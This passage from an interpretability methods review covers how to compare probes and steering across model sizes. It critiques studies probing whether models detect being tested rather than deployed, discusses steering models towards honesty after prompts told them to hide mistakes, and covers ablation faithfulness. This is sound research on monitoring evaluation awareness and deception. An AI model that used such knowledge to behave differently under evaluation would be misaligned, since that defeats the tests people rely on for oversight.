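The validation and test sets should differ in topic and template, or layer selection will favour layers that respond to the wording. Cooney and colleagues, for example, tune their detectors on 3,000 samples with separate questions and system prompts.

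When there are few items, setting some aside to choose the layer makes the final score noisier. Scoring on 200 items instead of 400 raises the standard error by about 40%. Researchers can avoid most of this added noise by choosing the layer on one half and scoring on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two scores.

Choosing the layer on held-out data removes the advantage deeper models gain from having more layers to search, but the layers chosen in different models may still be at different stages of computation. It is therefore also worth reporting the score at a depth fixed in advance and the full curve over layers. The best layer for a probe may not be the best one for steering.

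### Does test awareness grow with size?

The dispute between Chaudhary et al. and Manek involves nearly all of these choices. Both studies compute a direction at each layer from 203 pairs of prompts. They then project the activations for 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset onto that direction, average over tokens, and report the best layer.

Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models, but outside the excluded Qwen family they name only ten: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one GPT-OSS model. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a trend, and its largest model broke the family pattern, with a peak at layer 3. The paper draws a smoothed line through the points without giving an exponent or a measure of fit. The AUROC's distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5, so a power law cannot continue indefinitely and is a poor basis for forecasts about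 much larger models.

Using the distance from 0.5 has another drawback: a probe that ranks the items backwards counts as a success. With $n_1$ test items and $n_2$ deployment items, the standard error of an AUROC under pure chance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

or 0.029 for 200 of each. The expected distance from 0.5 is then 0.023 at a single layer, and higher at the best of many.

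Manek covers the families more densely:

| Model | Layers | Relative depth of best layer | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24 | 0.33 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0.96 | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 0.97 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 0.56 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 0.021 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 0.031 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.885 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 0.976 | 0.660 |
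| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 0.304 | 0.586 |

At an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error with 400 items is about 0.024, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.034 if their errors are independent. The gap between Qwen 14B and 32B is well within this noise. The drop from Qwen 3B to 7B is about three standard errors, but it is the largest of the 15 gaps between pairs of the six Qwen models. If all six had the same true AUROC, a gap this large would occur about 3% of the time. The drop from Gemma 2B to 27B is between four and five standard errors, which is too large for the choice of items to explain.

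However, these errors account only for the sampling of items, not for differences between training runs, noise in the directions computed from 203 pairs, or the choice of layer, which Manek made on the same 400 items. The Qwen dip also occurs at the model that has fewer layers than the next smaller one, and the last step in Gemma coincides with the end of distillation.

Manek also interprets the AUROC only up to sign, because the directions come from answer tokens while the scores average over the whole prompt. This matters a great deal for the apparent move to early layers. By the paper's definitions, the best layer in the 14B Qwen model is the first of 48, and the probe is applied to the residual stream before that layer acts. Each activation there is the token's embedding, a fixed vector for each vocabulary entry that contains no information about the surrounding text. An item's score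 is therefore an average of fixed token scores.

The probe's direction comes from answer tokens such as "A" and "B", so at this layer it can only be a difference between the embeddings of those letters. Its AUROC of 0.754 reflects the vocabulary of the test items and is hardly evidence that the model recognises a test. If the code counts layers from zero, the probe uses activations from one layer later, where the model has only begun to use context.

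Manek tentatively suggests that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that early layers can already access. A peak at the first layer does not fit this explanation. The shift is also hard to reconcile with the linear maps of Csordás and colleagues, who found that layers at equal relative depth correspond in two Qwen models. Between the same two models, Manek's peak moves from a relative depth of 0.96 to 0.021. However, the maps mostly reflect the directions with the most variation, so a property that accounts for little of the variation could still have moved without affecting them much.

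Nayan and colleagues partially replicated Manek's study, using the same kind of probe on a subset of the same dataset. For the chat-tuned Llama 3.2 models, their best AUROCs were 0.860 at 1B and 0.696 at 3B, close to Manek's 0.873 and 0.694 and at the same layers. Their Gemma 2 results differed from Manek's. Between 2B and 9B, their best AUROC rose from 0.687 to 0.707 in the chat-tuned models and from 0.675 to 0.755 in the base models, whereas Manek's fell from 0.756 to 0.660. Their best layer for the chat-tuned 9B model was layer 4, while Manek's was the next-to-last layer.

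They also ran each Qwen3 model with and without its "thinking" mode, which makes the model reason in writing before it answers. The weights are identical, but the best layer moved from 20 to 4 in the 8B model and from 33 to 6 in the 14B model. If a change of setting can move the best layer this far, a similar move between two model sizes is weak evidence that scale reorganised the network.

A single power law therefore seems unlikely to fit all model families, but the evidence for a shift from late to early layers is also weak. So far, the measured trend seems to depend at least as much on the set-up as on model size.

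### A design that could settle it

The best evidence would come from models trained for the purpose, in five or more sizes with the same data, tokenizer and training method, and with several random seeds at each size where the budget allows. Researchers could then use the spread between seeds to judge whether a difference between sizes is more than random variation. The next best option is to use released models, with at least five sizes in each of several families, and to analyse base and chat-tuned versions separately.

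The prompts should vary whether a request is a test independently of whether it looks like one. Devbunova's dataset does this by including tests and ordinary requests in both benchmark and casual format. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B trained only on tests in benchmark format and ordinary requests in casual format labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests in benchmark format as tests. Training on all four combinations cut this to 7.2%. But the casual tests all came from one collection of dialogues, so the second probe may have learned to recognise that collection. A stronger dataset would draw each combination from several sources and reserve entire sources for evaluating the probe.

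About 2,300 items would bring the standard error of each AUROC down to 0.01. Researchers should test every model on the same items. They can then estimate the uncertainty of each slope by resampling the items for all models together and choosing the layer again each time. They should set the direction's sign from the training data and keep it fixed. A probe computed the same way on the raw token embeddings would show how much of the score comes from vocabulary alone.

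The power law would then predict a rise in every model family, with similar exponents. The depth shift needs a different test, because the location of a maximum is very unstable. Researchers could fix two depths in advance, such as 25% and 90%, and check whether the score at the earlier depth rises relative to the score at the later depth as models grow.

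## Giving steering interventions equal strength

After choosing the models, layers and prompts, a researcher still needs a measure of steering strength that is comparable across models. Most experimenters report the coefficient $\alpha$ in $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), useful coefficients ranged from 5 to 25 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 100 to 250 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two models are about equally wide, so width can't explain a gap this large. The paper attributes the gap to Qwen's activations being generally longer, so that a vector of a given length changes them less.

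### The relative dose

The length of the added vector is $|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert$, and its strength also depends on the length of the activation it joins. Two steps remove both dependences. The experimenter divides $v$ by its own length, which gives a direction $d$ of length 1, and then makes the coefficient proportional to the activation's norm:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\, d$$

The added vector now has length $c\,\lVert h\rVert$, so $c$ is the relative dose. Researchers can convert older results in raw units using $c = |\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$, if they know both lengths. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses raw coefficients but reports this ratio next to them for the same reason.

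Relative length matters because of the normalisation before each layer. The usual operation divides the activation by its norm and multiplies by the square root of the width $n$:

$$N(h) = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

A learned factor for each coordinate follows, but it does not affect the argument. If $u$ is the unit vector along $h$, the next layer receives

$$N(h') = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{u + c\,d}{\lVert u + c\,d\rVert}$$

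The activation's original norm cancels, so the next layer's input depends only on the relative dose and the directions of the activation and the added vector. Doubling both vectors would leave that input unchanged.

If $d$ is perpendicular to the activation, a dose of $c$ rotates the activation by $\arctan c$. In our invented models, adding a vector of length 8 rotates the small model's activation by 14 degrees and the large model's by 5 degrees, while a dose of 100% rotates both by 45 degrees.

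Steering at very large doses no longer measures the model's response. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that when the experimenter steers every token and the dose grows without limit, the output approaches a fixed distribution that depends on the steering vector but not on the prompt. In their experiments, the loss levelled off at high strengths, as the proof predicts.

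### Which norm to use

Activations at the same layer vary in norm, so the researcher has to choose which norm to use when setting the steering strength. Raj uses the average norm over unsteered text, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis et al., 2026) scales the addition to each token's own norm.

The choice often matters little. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, 2026) found that, at a fixed layer in four models, the standard deviation of the activation norm at the last token of each prompt was only 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. But Aparin and Gaintseva (*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, 2026) found much larger variation in Gemma 2 than in Llama and Qwen models. They suspect that Gemma's additional normalisation steps are the cause.

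The unusually long activation of the first token is a bigger problem for averages. Take a prompt of 100 tokens in our small model, where 99 activations have norm 32 and the first is 310 times as long as each of the others. The average norm is then 131, so a dose of 25% of the average is 102% of the norm of every activation except the first. Researchers can leave out the first token and also use the median norm as a safeguard.

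Outlier coordinates distort the norm in a similar way. In many transformers, a few coordinates are far larger than the others. Suppose two coordinates have size 100 in each invented model and all the others have size 1. The norm rises from 32 to 145 in the small model and from 90.5 to 168 in the large one. A dose of 25% is now a vector of length 36 in the small model. That is 113% of the norm of the model's ordinary coordinates, compared with 46% in the large model. If the ordinary coordinates carry most of the useful information, the same dose has a stronger effect on the small model. It is therefore worth computing the norm with and without the largest few coordinates, or after applying the normalisation layer's learned factors, which may shrink the outliers.

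### How width and depth change the dose

In the invented models, norms grow with the square root of width because coordinates keep the same typical size. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) treat this scaling as a goal for training in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*. They want both the activation and the change that each training step makes to it to have norms proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. Smaller changes would vanish in very wide networks, and larger ones would blow up.

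To achieve this, they control the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A layer with $n_{in}$ inputs and $n_{out}$ outputs should have a spectral norm of about $\sqrt{n_{out}/n_{in}}$. It then turns an input of length $\sqrt{n_{in}}$ into an output of length up to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_{out}}{n_{in}}}\cdot\sqrt{n_{in}} = \sqrt{n_{out}}$$

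They show that initial weights and random inputs come close to this upper limit, and that the same rule works for weight updates. The condition is equivalent to maximal update parametrization, a recipe for scaling initial weights and learning rates that lets developers tune settings on a narrow network and reuse them on a wide one.

Standard parametrization does not satisfy the condition, so the square-root rule is a reasonable default, but it is not guaranteed to hold for released models. For example, Wu and colleagues measured irregular norms across the Qwen3 family.

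The part of the condition about changes also matters for steering. If training separates honest from dishonest text by shifting coordinates by amounts that do not depend on width, the gap between the two kinds of activation also grows with $\sqrt{n}$. A given relative dose then covers the same fraction of the gap in both models. If instead the gap has length 8 in both, a dose of 25% is as long as the gap in the small model and 2.8 times as long in the large one.

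Depth matters because the residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it, while the steering vector does not. Suppose that every layer adds a vector of the same length, unrelated to the others. The norm after $k$ layers is then proportional to $\sqrt{k}$, so a dose of $c$ at layer $\ell$ of a network with $L$ layers has shrunk by the end to

$$c_{\text{end}} = c\sqrt{\ell/L}$$

A 25% dose applied at half depth falls to 18% by the end of both invented models. The same dose applied at layer 12 falls to 18% in the small model but 10% in the large one. In this simple picture, dilution depends on relative depth, not on the number of layers that follow, and this is another reason to steer at equal relative depths.

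Later layers also respond to the added vector and may strengthen or cancel it. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* reports that the strength of tense and aspect in the activations grew with depth, roughly in step with the norm, which suggests that later layers keep reinforcing these natural features and so prevent their dilution. To test whether later layers also reinforce an injected vector, the experimenter can subtract the unsteered activation from the steered one at the last layer, project the difference onto $d$ and divide by the norm at that layer.

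### Why random directions do not fix the scale

Experimenters often compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. Dividing the steering vector's effect by the typical effect of the random vectors does not cancel the dependence on model size.

Suppose that a unit vector $w$ reads honesty from the activation, so that steering along $d$ changes the reading by $c\,\lVert h\rVert\,(w\cdot d)$. Now replace $d$ with a random unit vector $z$. We can rotate the axes so that $w$ lies along the first one, which makes $w\cdot z$ simply the first coordinate of $z$. The squares of the $n$ coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry each averages $1/n$. So $w\cdot z$ has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the ratio of the concept effect to the random effect is

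$$\frac{w\cdot d}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\,(w\cdot d)$$

With a dose of 25% and $w\cdot d = 0.2$ in both invented models, the result is:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Concept effect, relative to the norm | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Typical random effect, relative to the norm | 0.0078 | 0.0028 |
| Ratio | 6.4 | 18.1 |

The concept effect is identical in both models, but dividing it by the random effect makes it look 2.8 times larger in the large model, because random vectors there align less with the readout. If the two ratios had been equal, the large model's concept effect would have been 2.8 times smaller than the small model's. The factor will not be exactly 2.8 in practice, because real networks are not linear readouts and strong random vectors can damage the output at any width. Still, nothing guarantees that the random effect is independent of model size.

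The solution is to report both effect size and significance. Effect size is the change in behaviour at a given relative dose, minus the average change from random directions. Significance is how rarely a random direction has at least as large an effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) makes a similar distinction: it standardises effects on random controls and notes that the resulting index is not an effect size in the usual sense. Measuring significance requires many random directions. With only five, the number Wu and colleagues used, a test based on rank alone can't give a p-value below 1/6, and an estimate of the spread of random effects is off by about 35% on average.

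### Controls closer to the real direction

A vector drawn uniformly at random from all directions is an easy control to beat. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares it with two others, one of which is a random direction in the subspace spanned by the eight directions along which activations vary most. The effect of that control depends on the subspace's eight dimensions, so it does not shrink with model width as long as the readout overlaps with the subspace equally in both models.

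The other control builds the steering vector in the same way but randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference, which keeps the data and the method but removes the consistent link to honesty. This control works less well when the pairs are so clean that all the differences point the same way. Flipping signs then produces a short vector along the same line, and rescaling it to full length gives back the original direction or its opposite. *SteerCheck* therefore measures how much alignment with the original direction remains.

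Raj adds a control matched on side effects, in which the experimenter scales the control direction until it disturbs unrelated outputs as much as the steering vector does. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering vectors clearly outperformed these controls, as well as random and label-shuffled ones.

A steering vector can outperform random vectors even if its effect is not specific to the concept. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared directions of equal length in a Qwen model. The steering vector for the target task had a stronger effect than a random direction, but a steering vector for a different task was about as effective as the target task's vector. A test of honesty steering should therefore include vectors for other traits, such as politeness or confidence.

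### Other units of strength

Relative dose makes each push the same size relative to the whole activation. Researchers have also set the strength by how much the trait naturally varies, how much the push damages the model's predictions, or the final angle.

**The trait's natural spread.** *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B towards honesty after a system prompt had told them to hide their own mistakes. A coefficient of 1 moves an activation along the honesty direction by the distance between the honest and dishonest averages on that direction. Another method in the paper moves dishonest-looking tokens to a target set in standard deviations from the honest average.

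These units do not depend on width or on the overall scale of activations, but they do depend on the prompts and on averaging over tokens. More extreme instructions may widen the gap. If the tokens in a response varied independently, averaging over 100 of them would make the standard deviation ten times smaller than for single tokens, so comparisons between models need the same averaging.

Equal steps on the trait's own scale need not produce equal effects either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. It compared behaviours, not model sizes, but it gives little reason to expect that a step the size of the gap between honest and dishonest examples will have the same effect in every model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes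 From?* found that its effective steering vectors were much longer than natural changes in activation, and that their effect was close to zero when they were scaled to the natural length.

Models are more sensitive to some directions than to others. To compensate, *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) scales each vector until the model's prediction loss rises by 0.5, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 39%.

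Choosing strengths that raise the loss equally equalises overall damage, but a model that tolerates steering well is then steered more strongly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that at small strengths the loss rises with the square of the strength. Suppose the rise is $8c^2$ in the small model and $2c^2$ in the large one, and that these formulas hold up to a rise of 0.5. Matching the models at that rise gives the small one a strength of 25% and the large one 50%. If honesty improves equally in both, the models offer the same benefit for the same damage, but the large one needed twice the strength. Some of the rise in loss may also be the intended effect, since steering towards French makes English text harder to predict.

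A limit on lost benchmark accuracy works similarly. Raj picks the coefficient with the largest behavioural gain among those that keep the accuracy loss on three benchmarks within a budget. On new questions, only 37.5% of the nonzero settings chosen with a budget of 1 percentage point still improved the behaviour and stayed within budget, compared with 72.7% at 3 points. Such budgets can also favour small models, which may have less accuracy to lose. On a test with four options, a model that scores 30% is only about 5 points above guessing, whereas one that scores 85% is 60 points above.

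**Angle, with norm held separately.** Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two in seven models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each token a target cosine with the concept direction, written $\gamma$, and varied the norm independently. If the activation starts at right angles to the direction, the relative dose that reaches the target is

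$$c = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

A target of 0.3 needs a dose of 31%, and a target of 0.7 needs 98%, which also lengthens the activation by 40%.

The concepts studied, including truthfulness and toxicity, were encoded almost entirely in the direction of the activations. Probes worked about as well on activations scaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes given only the norm (the length) performed close to chance. The norm did affect text quality. At a target of 0.7, making activations 20% longer than before steering reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of about 1.8, with little change in the steering effect.

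This can happen even though normalisation removes the length before the next layer, because later layers add to the unnormalised stream. Turning an activation to a cosine of 0.7 while keeping its norm shrinks everything else in it to 71% of its former size, so later additions can more easily outweigh it. Aparin and Gaintseva offer a similar explanation, that a longer activation leaves more room for other information.

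| Unit | What it makes equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Relative dose | Length of the push compared with the activation | Share of the trait's natural range; response of later layers |
| Gap or standard deviation of the trait | Distance on the trait's own scale | Relative dose; how extreme the prompts were |
| Fixed rise in loss | Overall damage to prediction | Push needed to cause that damage |
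| Target angle | Final alignment with the direction | Norm; the push that each token receives |

Relative dose is probably the best main unit for comparing models of different sizes, because the researcher can set it without knowing anything about the trait or the model's behaviour. Recording the gap and the loss at each dose takes little extra work. If the large model is harder to steer by all of these units, we can be fairly confident that it really is harder to steer. If it is harder to steer by relative dose but not by gap, the reason may just be that honesty takes up a different share of its activations.

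### Dose-response curves

Comparing steering interventions at a single dose can be misleading, even in the right units. Wu and colleagues tried relative doses from 0 to 800% and found that the effect rose to a peak at a low or intermediate dose, then fell as steering degraded the output. The peak dose varied between models.

Here is what this can do to a comparison. Suppose both invented models have the same peak effect of 20, at a dose of 50% in the small model and 100% in the large one. If the effect follows $20\,x\,e^{1-x}$, where $x$ is the dose divided by the dose at the peak, the experimenter would see:

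| Relative dose | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16.5 | 10.6 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| 100% | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| 200% | 4.0 | 14.7 |

At a dose of 25% the large model seems harder to steer, and at 200% it seems much easier. Each result is accurate at its own dose, but neither describes the whole relationship between dose and effect.

The slope at multipliers near zero is a useful summary because it avoids the large multipliers at which the model's output breaks down. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) fitted a straight line to the model's preference for one answer over another at multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured preference as a difference in logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. Using logits avoids the flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1.

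Their slope is per unit of multiplier, so it still has to be converted to a slope per unit of relative dose. If a vector is 12% of the norm in one model and 27% in another, a slope of 1 per unit of multiplier becomes 8.3 in the first model and 3.7 in the second.

Tan and colleagues also found that, for several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the prompts. The effect also depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. Two models with the same average slope could therefore behave differently, so the comparison should also include the share of prompts on which steering has the opposite effect.

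### Does steering weaken in larger models?

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) found that the ratio of input bits to output bits controlled stayed between about 16 and 25 over two orders of magnitude of model size. Because this ratio counts bits, it does not measure how strongly a model responds to a direction for a trait such as honesty.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, studied a safety-relevant trait directly. They steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models towards and away from refusing harmful requests, trying every layer, and found that the largest effect shrank with size. They summarised the decline as

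$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $y$ is the peak effect and $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so nearly all of the decline comes between 7B and 13B. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit almost any three points that fall and level off, so the fit does not support an exponential law in particular.

The study did not report relative doses. Each vector had the average length of the differences between refusing and complying activations in that model, which is closer to a gap unit. If the vectors were equally long in all three models and coordinates kept their size, the relative dose would have been 11% lower at 13B than at 7B, and 29% lower at 70B, because the larger models are wider. The fitted effect fell more, by 56% and 61%. Width therefore does not explain the pattern unless the vectors also became shorter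 relative to the norm.

Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector with more computation in later layers. Simple dilution would not explain this, because steering worked best at about 40% of the depth, and if layer outputs are unrelated, a vector added there keeps 63% of its relative dose at the end of any model. The later layers of the larger models would therefore have to actively counteract the vector. A lack of room to improve could also be part of the explanation. Steering away from refusal worked much better than steering towards it in all three models, which the researchers attribute to safety training having already pushed refusal close to its maximum.

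### An apparent rise, and what happened to it

Wu and colleagues steered 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris or Einstein, and studied the trend with size in five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B. At first they found the opposite trend, with the effect rising steadily with size. In that test they used raw vectors with one fixed layer and coefficient, and scored the effect by the probability of the target's first token. But the raw vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size.

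They then introduced four controls:

1. They chose the layer and dose on some concepts and scored the others.
2. They used unit-length directions and relative doses.
3. They required the Paris direction to favour Paris over a paired concept, Tokyo, and the Tokyo direction to do the reverse, while random directions did neither.
4. They compared the scores with null results and gave confidence intervals.

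With these controls and 24 concepts, steering worked at every model size. The change in log-probability in favour of the target rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73, so there was no clear trend, though a moderate rise is possible. All five models did best at about 80% of their depth. At a hand-picked setting, two thirds of the way through the model with a dose of 100%, the share of concepts that passed every test was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 from the smallest model to the largest. These results could be mistaken for a collapse of steering in larger models.

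The evidence for a flat trend is weaker than the interval suggests. The researchers computed the interval by resampling concepts, which does not capture differences between separately trained models. The average effects for the five models were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. An ordinary straight-line fit to these averages gives a similar slope, but its interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3, which allows for a large rise or a large fall. The slope also compares each model at its own best dose, so it describes the maximum effect of steering, not the response to equal doses.

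Steering effects may even decline in larger models. Four of the five models with at least 24 billion parameters had effects of 7.1 or less, while only two of the 12 smaller models did. Adding the 32B Qwen3 model, with an effect of 4.9, would change the slope from about +0.3 to −0.7 per doubling of model size. Wu and colleagues searched fewer layers and doses in the large models and could have missed the peaks, so they do not conclude that effects decline. Repeating the finer search at 32B would take little compute and would test whether they missed a peak there.

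### Which correction removed the trend

To find out which choice had created the apparent rise, Wu and colleagues kept the same concepts and controlled score and tested all four combinations of raw or relative units with a fixed or held-out setting. None showed a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 (95% interval −0.02 to +0.62) with raw units and a fixed setting, and +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05) with relative units and a held-out setting. The researchers attributed the much wider second interval to using fewer prompts per concept.

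They conclude that the rise appeared only when raw units, a fixed setting and the first-token score were used together, and that correcting any one of them removes it. The evidence is strongest for the score. With raw units and a fixed setting, the trend was no longer significant once the score compared the target with a paired concept. Correcting the units did not lower the slope, but this does not prove that raw units are harmless or that the trend is gone, because the slope's interval only just includes zero. The case for relative units rests more on the arithmetic of normalisation and the irregular vector lengths than on this comparison.

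As Wu and colleagues caution, equal relative doses may still not be equal functional doses, because a layer's weights may amplify one direction and nearly cancel another. If the next layer responds twice as strongly to the honesty direction in the small model, a dose of 25% has twice the effect there, even though the activations in both models have turned by the same angle. This sensitivity may be part of what the researcher wants to measure, so correcting for it would remove a real difference. That is a good reason to keep relative dose on the horizontal axis and report the functional response separately.

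### A procedure for comparing sizes

1. **Fix the units.** Compute a unit-length direction in each model. Measure the typical norm at each layer on neutral text, without the first token, and check how much a few large coordinates contribute.
2. **Sweep dose and layer.** Apply the same relative doses at the same relative depths in every model, in both directions and far enough to pass the peak. Run random directions and directions for other traits through the same grid.
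3. **Select on held-out concepts.** Choose the best layer and dose on one set of concepts, or on one set of scenarios for a single trait such as honesty, and score them on another.
4. **Report the whole curve.** For each model, plot the change in behaviour and the rise in loss against relative dose. Give the slope near zero, the height and dose of the peak, and the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, with significance against the controls in a separate column.

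## Computing the share of a behaviour that ablated components carry

Ablation tests how much of a behaviour depends on components the model already uses, whereas steering tests how the model responds to something added from outside. Researchers ablate the components and express the resulting drop in the behaviour as a share of the whole behaviour. This share has no units, so doubling every behavioural score in the large model would leave it unchanged. However, it depends on what replaces the ablated components and on what counts as the whole behaviour.

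### Mediated share and faithfulness

Take a set of components $C$, such as twenty attention heads (the units that work in parallel in the attention part of each layer). The experimenter measures a behavioural score, such as how strongly the model prefers an honest answer to a dishonest one, under four conditions: $Y$ with the model intact, $Y_{-C}$ with $C$ ablated, $Y_C$ with everything except $C$ ablated, and $Y_0$ with everything ablated. The intact effect is $Y - Y_0$. The mediated share is the fraction of it that disappears when the experimenter ablates $C$:

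$$\text{share}(C) = \frac{Y - Y_{-C}}{Y - Y_0}$$

Faithfulness is the fraction that survives when the experimenter ablates everything else:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{Y_C - Y_0}{Y - Y_0}$$

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of faithfulness to benchmark methods for finding circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task.

If the four scores are 5, 2, 3 and 1, in the order above, the share is 3/4 and the faithfulness is 2/4. Dividing the loss by $Y$ would give a share of 3/5, so shares computed this simpler way are comparable between two models only if both models score 0 when fully ablated.

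The effect in the intact model also has to be well above the noise, which can rule out the smallest models. In MIB, GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) completes 92% of one set of sentences correctly but gets none of the additions right. Any share computed for addition would therefore be a ratio of two numbers near zero.

### Why the two numbers need not add up to 1

Suppose two components, A and B, produce a behaviour between them. The share and faithfulness of A depend on how the two combine:

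| How A and B combine | Share of A | Faithfulness of A |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0% | 100% |
| Both are needed | 100% | 0% |
| Their effects add, with 80% from A | 80% | 80% |

The two numbers are equal when effects add, but can otherwise differ completely. The share of A and the faithfulness of everything except A always add up to 1, because both depend on the same ablated model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the faithfulness of everything except A as "completeness", where a perfect circuit scores 0.

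The distinction comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits a total effect into the parts that travel along different paths. Here the total effect is the change in score when the experimenter replaces a prompt $a$ with a counterpart $a'$ that lacks the relevant information. An indirect effect is the part that passes through one component $M$, and there are two ways to measure it. The experimenter can run the model on $a'$ and restore the component's value from $a$, or run it on $a$ and remove that value:

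$$\text{restoring} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$
$$\text{removing} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the removal effect equals the restoration effect plus an interaction, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model. Such interactions are hard to avoid in transformers, because the residual stream carries information around every component and later layers combine that information nonlinearly with the component's output. The interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far changing the prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how curved the later computation is. The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts are nearly identical.

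The main example is indirect object identification, a task in which the model should continue "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". The score is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Restoring one attention head in GPT-2 Small raised the score by 2.58, but removing it lowered the score by only 0.29.

The same happens with whole circuits. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task, out of 144. Replacing the heads' activations with those from a prompt without a repeated name lowered the score as follows:

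| Ablated heads | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

The circuit's share is 4.75/3.68, or 129%. It exceeds 100% because the other heads push towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68, or 61%. The other heads have a share of 39% and a faithfulness of −29%. On 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating every head, so the circuit's share above 100% is not an artefact of averaging.

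Negative faithfulness means that the circuit alone does worse than a model with everything ablated. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports many such cases in GPT-2, down to −0.85 for a circuit tested on the same kind of sentence that the method used to find it.

Interactions may also change with model size. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* ranked heads by removal and by restoration. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small on both the name task and a year-comparison task. It fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium on the name task and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the year task. If larger models have more redundancy, the share carried by any one group of heads will fall even though the group could still produce the behaviour alone. Reporting faithfulness alongside the share shows when this happens.

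### The choices behind an ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that define an ablation: the size of the units, whether to cut units or the connections between them, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to remove or restore the signal, and whether to act on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same choices. They found that small changes in method often changed faithfulness scores greatly, and concluded that the scores reflect the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

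Later work has settled part of this, although no single replacement value is right for every question. The interaction term explains why removing components and restoring them give different results. MIB provides a shared convention, with fixed counterpart prompts, a logit difference as the score, and a fully ablated baseline.

Ablation replaces a component's value with another, which can be chosen in several ways. Zero ablation is the simplest, but zero is arbitrary and the component may never take that value in normal use. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of prompts, which removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Resampling uses the component's value on another prompt, so the replacement is at least a value that actually occurs.

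Mean ablation is a fairly lenient test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that it was much harder for circuits to pass even one part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test based on resampling. However, resampling from a matched partner cannot detect a component whose activation is the same on both prompts of a pair.

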